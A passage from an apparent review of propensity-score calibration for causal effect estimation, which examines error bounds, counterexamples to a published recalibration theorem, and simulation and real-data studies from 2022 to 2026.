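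The order of the scores matters too, at least in practice. A model that outputs 0.8 for mild patients and 0.2 for severe ones is separable, but isotonic regression cannot reverse a ranking, so it would turn both outputs into 0.5.

### The error bound

The central quantity in the paper is the relative error of the propensity. Write $e_1=e$ and $Q_1=Q$ for the treated, and $e_0=1-e$ and $Q_0=1-Q$ for the untreated. If the outcome has finitely many possible values, $m$ of them, none larger than $K$ in absolute value, then the asymptotic error of IPTW is at most

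$$2mK\,\max_{y,t}\,E_{R_{y,t}}\left|1-\frac{e_t(X)}{Q_t(X)}\right|.$$

The distribution $R_{y,t}$ weights each kind of patient by how often such patients would have outcome $y$ under treatment $t$. The bound is zero when $Q=e$, but it can be very loose. For the hospital model that outputs 0.1 instead of 0.2, the bound is 2.77, although the actual error is 0.49 and no effect on recovery can exceed 1.

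Deshpande and Kuleshov write that, to their knowledge, this is the first bound to relate the accuracy of IPTW directly to the quality of a model's probabilities. Tan had already bounded the bias in the treated group's mean in *Regularized calibrated estimation of propensity scores with model misspecification and high-dimensional data* (2017). That bound is the root mean square of $e/Q-1$ times the root mean square of the outcome under treatment.

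### Does recalibration always tighten the bound?

Theorem 3.6 of the 2024 paper states that, with unlimited calibration data, the recalibrated model's bound is never higher than the original model's, and is strictly lower unless recalibration changes nothing. The abstract in the conference proceedings also says that calibration "strictly improves" the bound. However, the paper's own definitions lead to counterexamples to this claim.

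Suppose the true propensity is 0.1 for 80% of people and 0.9 for the other 20%, and the outcome equals the treatment ($Y=T$), so the true ATE is 1. A model outputs 0.4 for everyone. The actual treatment rate is 0.26, so recalibration changes every output to 0.26. In the second case below, half of the people have a propensity of 0.1 and the other half have 0.5. Recalibration changes a constant output of 0.5 to 0.3.

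| | Case 1: output 0.4 | Recalibrated to 0.26 | Case 2: output 0.5 | Recalibrated to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative error, treated | 0.850 | 0.985 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Average relative error, untreated | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.286 |
| Larger of the two (IPTW bound) | 0.850 | 0.985 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Sum of the two (AIPW bound) | 1.417 | 1.331 | 0.800 | 0.952 |
| IPTW estimate if $Y=T$ (truth: 1) | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

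The IPTW bound is a fixed multiple of the larger term, and in both cases it rises while the estimate becomes exactly right. The appendix has a parallel theorem for AIPW, whose bound is the outcome model's largest error times the sum of the two terms. That bound falls in the first case but rises in the second, so that theorem fails too.

The mistake is in the choice of loss. Nobody observes $e$, so Deshpande and Kuleshov replace it with the actual treatment $T$, train the recalibrator on $|1-T/Q|$, and treat this loss as strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimizes it on average. But for a unit with treatment probability $p$ and prediction $q$, the expected loss is

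$$p\,\frac{1-q}{q}+(1-p),$$

which keeps falling as $q$ rises and is smallest at $q=1$. A recalibrator trained this way would predict certain treatment for everyone. Adding the corresponding loss for the untreated doesn't repair it, because the minimum is then where the predicted odds equal the square root of the true odds. For $p=0.1$ that means predicting 0.25. Recalibration with an ordinary proper loss, such as the log loss, does lead to calibrated probabilities, but these need not minimize the average of $|1-e/Q|$.

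Recalibration can worsen the estimate itself, not only the bound on its bias. The sum in the table is exactly the largest bias IPTW can have if mean outcomes may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so in the second case recalibration increases the worst possible bias. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 for treated people in the half with propensity 0.5, and 0 for everyone else. The true ATE is 0.5. The uncalibrated model has the correct propensity for that half and gives exactly 0.5, while the recalibrated one gives 0.83. This rules out any theorem that recalibration always improves the estimate, although it may still do so in most real datasets.

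### Calibrating the weights directly

In *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (van der Laan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Lars van der Laan, a statistician then at the University of Washington, and his co-authors observe that a propensity score can be well calibrated even when its inverse is not. They therefore use a loss suited to inverse weights, the squared *relative* gap between each score and the treated share at that score.

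For the weight $\alpha$ that a unit would get if treated, their loss is $T\alpha^2-2\alpha$. Its expected value is $p\alpha^2-2\alpha$, which is smallest at $\alpha=1/p$, the correct weight. Minimizing it also minimizes the mean squared error of the weights among treated units, and this gives a sound replacement for Theorem 3.6. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with $\mu_1(X)$ for the mean outcome under treatment,

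$$|\text{bias of the treated mean}|\le\sqrt{E\left[e\left(\tfrac{1}{Q}-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{E[e\,\mu_1^2]}.$$

Exact recalibration never raises the first factor, and lowers it unless the model was already calibrated. The quantity under the root falls from 4.85 to 4.38 in the first case above and from 3.20 to 2.67 in the second.

Van der Laan and colleagues look for the weights that minimize the new loss among those that never increase as the score rises, and show that these are the inverses of ordinary isotonic regression outputs. Each weight is the number of units in a group merged by the regression, divided by the number of treated units in that group. The procedure is almost the same as Deshpande and Kuleshov's isotonic option with cross-validated predictions.

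The remaining differences concern infinite weights, which had led Daniele Ballinari and Nora Bearth to conclude in 2024 that isotonic calibration was unusable with AIPW. Van der Laan and colleagues calibrate the treated and untreated groups separately and credit this with avoiding the problem. With two treatment options, however, one isotonic fit is simply one minus the other. The protection seems to come instead from fitting the calibrator on the same units that it then weights. The units that share a treated unit's calibrated score always include that unit itself, so the score is above zero and the weight is finite.

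Under conditions that include overlap, they prove that the calibration error of the weights shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ regardless of the number of covariates, so a thousand times as much data reduces it about a hundredfold. They also prove that the weights are nearly as accurate as those given by the best decreasing function of the original scores. Such functions include plain inversion and capping at any threshold.

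The third result is that the AIPW estimate is asymptotically normal with the smallest possible large-sample variance if some decreasing function of the original scores converges to the true inverse propensity, the outcome model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/6}$, and the product of the two errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The original scores can thus be distorted, as an overconfident network's might be, as long as they rank units correctly. This condition resembles separability but also requires the correct order, and the result would not help the constant model.

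A companion paper, *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone, 2024), calibrates the outcome model too. The AIPW estimate remains consistent when one of the two models is wrong, but its usual confidence intervals may then be invalid. Van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone prove that calibrating both models can restore valid intervals if one model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, even if the other model converges arbitrarily slowly or to the wrong function. The result also requires a condition on how the two models' errors relate, and intervals that allow for a wrong model require a bootstrap. In their view, the theory in earlier work on propensity calibration, including Deshpande and Kuleshov's, shows little more than that calibration can reduce estimation error.

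### Two other meanings of calibration

Tan uses "calibrated" in a sense that comes from survey sampling. Instead of fitting a logistic propensity model by maximum likelihood, he chooses its coefficients so that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{t_i}{Q(x_i)}-1\right)f(x_i)=0$$

for a list of covariates $f$. After weighting, the treated group then has the same average of each covariate as the whole sample. A second set of coefficients does this for the untreated, so each patient has two fitted propensity scores. With many covariates an exact solution may not exist, and Tan adds a penalty that allows each average to differ by a small amount.

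This is the same kind of equation as the calibration condition earlier in this section, with chosen covariates in place of functions of the score. Balancing $f$ makes IPTW correct if the mean outcomes are linear in $f$, while calibrated probabilities make it correct if the mean outcomes depend only on the score. The constant hospital model has calibrated probabilities but fails Tan's condition, because severe cases make up 80% of its weighted treated group and 50% of all patients. Balancing would reveal that error only if the analyst included severity among the chosen covariates.

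The other meaning concerns predictions of the treatment effect itself. In *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects*, van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023) call a predictor calibrated if, for example, the patients for whom it predicts a benefit of 0.1 benefit by 0.1 on average. They split its mean squared error into a calibration error and a "distortion", which is the variance of the true effects among patients with the same prediction. If half of the patients gain 0.3 and half lose 0.1, predicting 0.1 for everyone gives no calibration error but a distortion of 0.04.

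Calibrating the outcome models separately does not achieve this. In the hospital example, a model that predicts each group's overall recovery rate is calibrated for both groups, but the difference between its two predictions is the misleading −0.20. Van der Laan and colleagues instead fit an isotonic regression for the effect, using both a propensity model and an outcome model, and the method works if either model is accurate enough. Because extreme propensity scores can cause problems here too, Deshpande and Kuleshov suggest recalibrating the propensities before calibrating the effects.

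## Tests of calibrated propensity scores, 2022 to 2026

No theorem guarantees that recalibration improves an effect estimate, so the practical case for it rests mostly on simulations, where the true effect is known. In an early test from outside Kuleshov's group, Gutman, Karavani and Shimoni reported that recalibration reduced the error of IPTW estimates. They posted their study, *Propensity score models are better when post-calibrated*, in November 2022, seven months before the first version of Deshpande and Kuleshov's paper, which does not cite it even in its final form.

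### Distorting known propensities and repairing them

In their first experiment, Gutman and colleagues simulated 10,000 units with four covariates and a true effect of 5. They then distorted the true propensities by multiplying their log odds by a constant, rather than fitting a propensity model. Doubling the log odds turns a propensity of 0.2 into about 0.06, which raises a treated unit's weight from 5 to 17. Halving them gives 0.33 and a weight of 3. Platt scaling then reduced both the miscalibration and the error of the effect estimate.

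The online appendix to the later version, *Improving Inverse Probability Weighting by post-calibrating its propensity scores*, published in *Epidemiology*, repeats this on 1,000 datasets for each distortion. Overconfidence did more harm than underconfidence. With doubled log odds, each 0.01 of calibration error that Platt scaling removed was associated with a median fall of about 0.39 in the error of the estimate, compared with 0.09 with halved log odds.

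The second experiment used real covariates from a study of pregnancies (4,802 observations, 58 covariates) with simulated treatments and outcomes. Gutman and colleagues fitted plain and regularized logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Recalibration improved the tree-based models most, and some then beat the logistic models. Logistic regression improved little because it was already fairly well calibrated. All five datasets came from one simulation design, chosen partly for its decent overlap, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder cases.

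Recalibration did not consistently improve covariate balance, and Gutman and colleagues concluded that balance did not explain the gain. Their finding is better evidence against their measure of balance than against balance as the explanation. They used the largest standardized difference on any single covariate, which ignores the signs of the differences and the covariates' coefficients. In the first experiment, the outcome was linear in the covariates, and one covariate's coefficient was three times as large as the others'. With a linear outcome and weights that add up to one in each group, the error of the estimate is, apart from noise, the sum of the remaining differences in covariate means, each multiplied by that covariate's coefficient. A better estimate then has to come from better balance in this weighted sense.

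The appendix also reports that recalibration barely changed estimates from matching or stratification, which depend mainly on how the scores rank the units. When the researchers hid one confounder from the models, recalibration generally made the IPTW estimates worse, most clearly for gradient boosting. The simulation's coefficients suggest that recalibration removed an upward bias that had partly offset the downward bias from the hidden confounder. The other three covariates together bias the estimate upwards, and underconfident scores only partly correct for them. When the models were instead given a noisy version of the hidden covariate, recalibration helped consistently.

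### The drug simulations

The experiments in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* begin with a simulated drug that shortens recovery. The covariates are gender, age and severity, and four settings differ in who gets the drug. Logistic regression supplies the propensities, isotonic regression recalibrates them, and the resulting weights go into the training of a random forest that predicts recovery time. The estimated effect is the ratio of mean recovery time with the drug to mean recovery time without it. These are the average errors over ten repetitions:

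| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.498 | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.280 |
| Plain propensities | 0.348 | 0.211 | 0.164 | 0.075 |
| Trimmed at 0.001 | 0.481 | 0.210 | 0.153 | 0.074 |
| Covariate balancing (Tan's method) | 0.509 | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.092 |
| Calibrated | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.148 | 0.048 |
| Fall in ECE after recalibration | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

Calibration beats plain propensities in all four settings. It also beats trimming in all four, though by only 0.005 in setting C. Balancing performs best in B, by a narrow margin. The gain from calibration is by far the largest in A, where ECE improves least, so the size of the gain does not match the improvement in calibration.

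A more basic problem with the design is that treatment in all four settings is a fixed function of the covariates. In C, for instance, everyone over 50 with a severity above 0.7 gets the drug and nobody else does. Every true propensity is therefore 0 or 1, which breaks the overlap assumption. An analyst who knew the true propensities would give every patient a weight of 1 and get the unweighted estimate, which has the largest error in B, C and D and nearly the largest in A. The gains therefore can't have come from the recalibrated scores being closer to the true propensities.

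The printed outcome formula is also probably missing an exponential. Deshpande and Kuleshov give the true ratio as 0.368, which is $1/e$. That is correct if $2+0.5x_1+0.03x_2+2x_3-t$ is the logarithm of the mean recovery time, but they print it as the mean itself. As printed, the formula gives a mean of about 4.5 without the drug and 3.5 with it, a ratio of 0.78.

In an additional test, patients in setting D receive treatment with probability 0.99 or 0.01 instead of 1 or 0. This restores some overlap, which makes the test more informative. Recalibration lowered the average error for all six propensity models. For logistic regression, the error fell from 0.031 to 0.016, and the gains were similar for a linear support vector machine and AdaBoost (which combines many simple classifiers). For the other three models, including a neural network, the gains were no more than about one standard error.

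Deshpande and Kuleshov also measured the error in individual effects, and say that calibration consistently reduced it. The error fell in A, B and C, but in D it was 0.031 with plain scores and 0.032 with calibrated ones.

### The handwritten digits again

The image test reuses the 2022 example, in which a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 stands in for a binary proxy and the true effect is zero. Plain propensities now gave an average error of 0.107 (standard error 0.029) and recalibrated ones 0.095 (0.005). The difference is less than half the standard error of the plain result, but recalibration made the results much more stable across repetitions and lowered the ECE by 0.137.

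In 2022, the error of IPTW on the pictures was 5.050. Most of the drop to 0.107 came before any recalibration. Trimming is the likely cause, since the 2024 runs trimmed all scores at 0.01, which capped every weight at 100. Most of the remaining error is probably due to hidden confounding. Even perfect propensities given the proxy lead to an estimate of −0.092, so the calibrated model has almost no room to improve.

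The comparison is only suggestive because the two set-ups differed. The unweighted estimate should have an error of about 0.095 under the printed distribution, but Deshpande and Kuleshov report 0.187 with pictures and 0.176 with the binary proxy.

### Simulated genome-wide studies

The GWAS tests simulate 4,000 people with 100 SNPs, one of which affects the trait. The error is the length of the vector of differences between true and estimated effects. In the "spatial" datasets, a person's ancestry is a position on a square, and a smaller $\alpha$ moves people towards the corners. The Balding–Nichols dataset has three distinct populations, and the last two datasets take their ancestry patterns from real genome collections.

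| Dataset | IPTW, plain | IPTW, calibrated | LMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, $\alpha=0.1$ | 12.56 | 8.13 | 10.24 |
| Spatial, $\alpha=0.3$ | 10.22 | 8.69 | 9.58 |
| Spatial, $\alpha=0.5$ | 9.09 | 8.32 | 8.15 |
| Balding–Nichols | 14.36 | 13.62 | 13.13 |
| Human Genome Diversity Project | 11.62 | 10.86 | 10.09 |
| 1000 Genomes Project | 11.76 | 9.57 | 9.44 |

Calibration lowers the mean error in all six datasets. The LMM has a lower mean error than calibrated IPTW in four of them, but only two of the six differences exceed two standard errors, one favoring calibrated IPTW (at $\alpha=0.1$) and the other favoring the LMM (on the Diversity Project data). When Deshpande and Kuleshov varied the share of SNPs that affect the trait from 1% to 10%, calibrated IPTW had the lowest mean error every time, though noise could explain the difference in each case. It is fair to say that calibrated IPTW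 matches the LMM, but showing that it outperforms the LMM would need more data. AIPW with calibrated scores did worse than calibrated IPTW on every dataset in the table, most clearly on Balding–Nichols (16.81 against 13.62).

The evidence that recalibration improves bad propensity models is much stronger. Deshpande and Kuleshov tried five models with AIPW on the six datasets, and recalibration lowered the mean error in all 30 cases. Naive Bayes was very overconfident, with errors from 87 to 583 before recalibration and from 8.5 to 17 afterwards. AdaBoost seems to have had the opposite problem. Its uncalibrated errors were almost identical to those of the unadjusted analysis in every dataset, presumably because its raw scores were all so close to 0.5 that the weights hardly differed. The scores still ranked the units informatively, and recalibration used that ranking to reduce the error from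 16.2 to 8.5 at $\alpha=0.1$.

A larger run with 1,000 SNPs compared errors and speed:

| Method | Error (standard error) | SNPs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, plain | 1,456 (185) | 68.6 |
| Naive Bayes, calibrated | 18.2 (1.7) | 47.6 |
| Logistic regression, plain | 27.9 (4.7) | 20.1 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated | 23.6 (3.8) | 19.5 |
| LMM | 19.9 (3.6) | not reported |

These runs also trimmed scores at 0.01. That cap probably prevented poor results in the image experiment, but it didn't prevent them with naive Bayes. Recalibration clearly has a benefit here that trimming at the usual threshold doesn't.

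In 2022 Deshpande and colleagues regarded propensity methods as impractical for GWAS, but according to the 2024 abstract, calibrated scores speed up GWAS analysis more than twofold. That figure compares calibrated naive Bayes with calibrated logistic regression. The paper gives no speed for the LMM, the method geneticists use. The experiments were also much smaller than a real study. Each propensity model takes all the other SNPs as covariates, so the work per SNP grows with the number of SNPs. If it grows in proportion, a million SNPs would take the laptop used for the experiments about eight months, although the job would be easy to divide among many machines.

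### Calibration within double machine learning

Double machine learning (DML) is AIPW with flexible propensity and outcome models, each of which makes predictions only for units outside its training data. Ballinari and Bearth (2024), in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, tested six recalibration methods in DML. They drew 1,000 simulated samples for each combination of two outcome functions and three propensity functions, with 30 covariates and a true effect of 0.5. The propensity functions range in difficulty from a logistic curve with good overlap to a highly non-linear function with values from 0.05 to 0.95.

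The table gives root mean squared errors for samples of 2,000. "Truncated" means weights that were normalized and truncated but not recalibrated, and lasso is a regularized linear or logistic regression.

| Setting | Models | No calibration | Truncated | Platt | Venn–Abers | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy outcome, easy propensities | Random forest | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1.216 |
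| Hard outcome, extreme propensities | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.136 | 0.065 | 0.067 | 1.859 |
| Hard outcome, extreme propensities | Gradient boosting | 0.199 | 0.198 | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.386 |
| Hard outcome, extreme propensities | Lasso | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.285 | 0.075 | 1.515 |

In the easy setting no correction was needed, and every method except isotonic regression left the error about the same. In the hard setting recalibration could cut the error by half or more, almost entirely by reducing bias. Confidence intervals also improved. With gradient boosting, the nominal 95% interval contained the true effect in 7.5% of samples before recalibration and in 93.4% after Venn–Abers. Truncating the weights hardly helped, so extreme weights were not the main problem. The advantage of recalibration over plain DML shrank as the sample size grew to 8,000.

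Isotonic regression failed everywhere, because it pushed some scores to exactly 0 or 1. Venn–Abers calibration avoids this with a small change. For each new unit it fits the isotonic regression twice, once with the unit added as untreated and once as treated, and combines the two results $p_0$ and $p_1$ into

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

If $p_0=0$ and $p_1=0.05$, the score is about 0.048 and a treated unit gets a weight of 21 instead of an infinite one.

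Ballinari and Bearth write that in the hardest setting every method except isotonic regression at least halved the error, but their results for the lasso contradict this. Platt scaling raised the error from 0.159 to 0.285, two other methods also raised it, a third left it about the same, and only Venn–Abers reduced it. Platt scaling also more than tripled the standard deviation of the estimates, which suggests that the fitted curve introduced some extreme scores. With extreme propensities and an easy outcome, Platt scaling hurt the lasso too, though less.

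Part of the reason may be that both Gutman and colleagues and Ballinari and Bearth fit the Platt curve to the predicted probability itself. Such a curve can't leave a correct model unchanged, whereas one fitted to the log odds can, with $a=1$ and $b=0$. Ballinari and Bearth prove that, under certain conditions, recalibration does not alter DML's large-sample distribution, and note that their version of Platt scaling fails those conditions for this reason.

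They recommend using the Brier score to choose among the methods. The hospital example showed that a lower Brier score does not always mean better weights, but the models in that example separated patients differently. Recalibrated versions of one model rank the units nearly the same way, so differences in their Brier scores mostly reflect calibration.

### Sample splitting, small samples and poor overlap

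To fit the recalibrator on held-out data, Ballinari and Bearth split each held-out fold again and use part of it. With 2,000 units and five folds in each round of splitting, each recalibrator would be fitted on only 320 units. Deshpande and Kuleshov's single recalibrator would be fitted on all 2,000, but those data include the treatments of the units it then reweights.

Rabenseifner, Klaassen and colleagues compared such schemes in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025). Their simulations combined logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting with Platt, isotonic and Venn–Abers calibration, and varied the sample size, the overlap and the share of treated units. They found that recalibration reduced the variance of inverse-weighted estimates, including in small samples and with poor overlap, and that flexible learners such as gradient boosting benefited most.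 Where the uncalibrated estimates were already good, recalibration did not make them worse as long as the splitting scheme was suitable.

They also reran the drug simulation, this time assigning treatment at random according to each patient's propensity. The large gain for logistic regression did not reappear, which is consistent with the suspicion that the result in setting A was due in large part to its fixed treatment rule. Calibration and covariate balancing performed almost equally well, whereas Deshpande and Kuleshov had found that calibration performed much better in two of their four settings. The study is now a chapter of Rabenseifner (2026), *Causal Estimation and Predictive Uncertainty*, a dissertation defended in Hamburg in April 2026. The chapter also contains proofs, but it tests the methods only on simulated data.

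### A language course in Switzerland

Among these studies, only Ballinari and Bearth's applies calibration to real treatments and outcomes. They used records of 80,706 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, of whom 2,412 took a language course. They estimated the course's effect on the number of months worked in the following half-year. A negative effect is plausible over such a short period because people taking a course have less time to look for a job.

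With a random forest, the estimate on the full data was −0.594 months without calibration and −0.587 with Platt scaling. In a quarter of the data, Platt scaling only moved the estimate from −0.678 to −0.669. It made more difference in a random eighth of the data, with about 300 treated people, where it had the best Brier score and moved the estimate from −0.730 to −0.614, much closer to the full-sample result.

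The uncalibrated forest was a weak propensity model. Its Brier score on the full data was 0.0287, only slightly better than the 0.0290 from predicting the overall treatment rate of 3% for everyone. Platt scaling improved the score to 0.0280. In the smallest sample, it moved the estimate closer to the full-sample figure but raised the standard error from 0.063 to 0.089. The full-sample figure is only an approximation of the true effect, since a hidden confounder such as motivation would bias it too.
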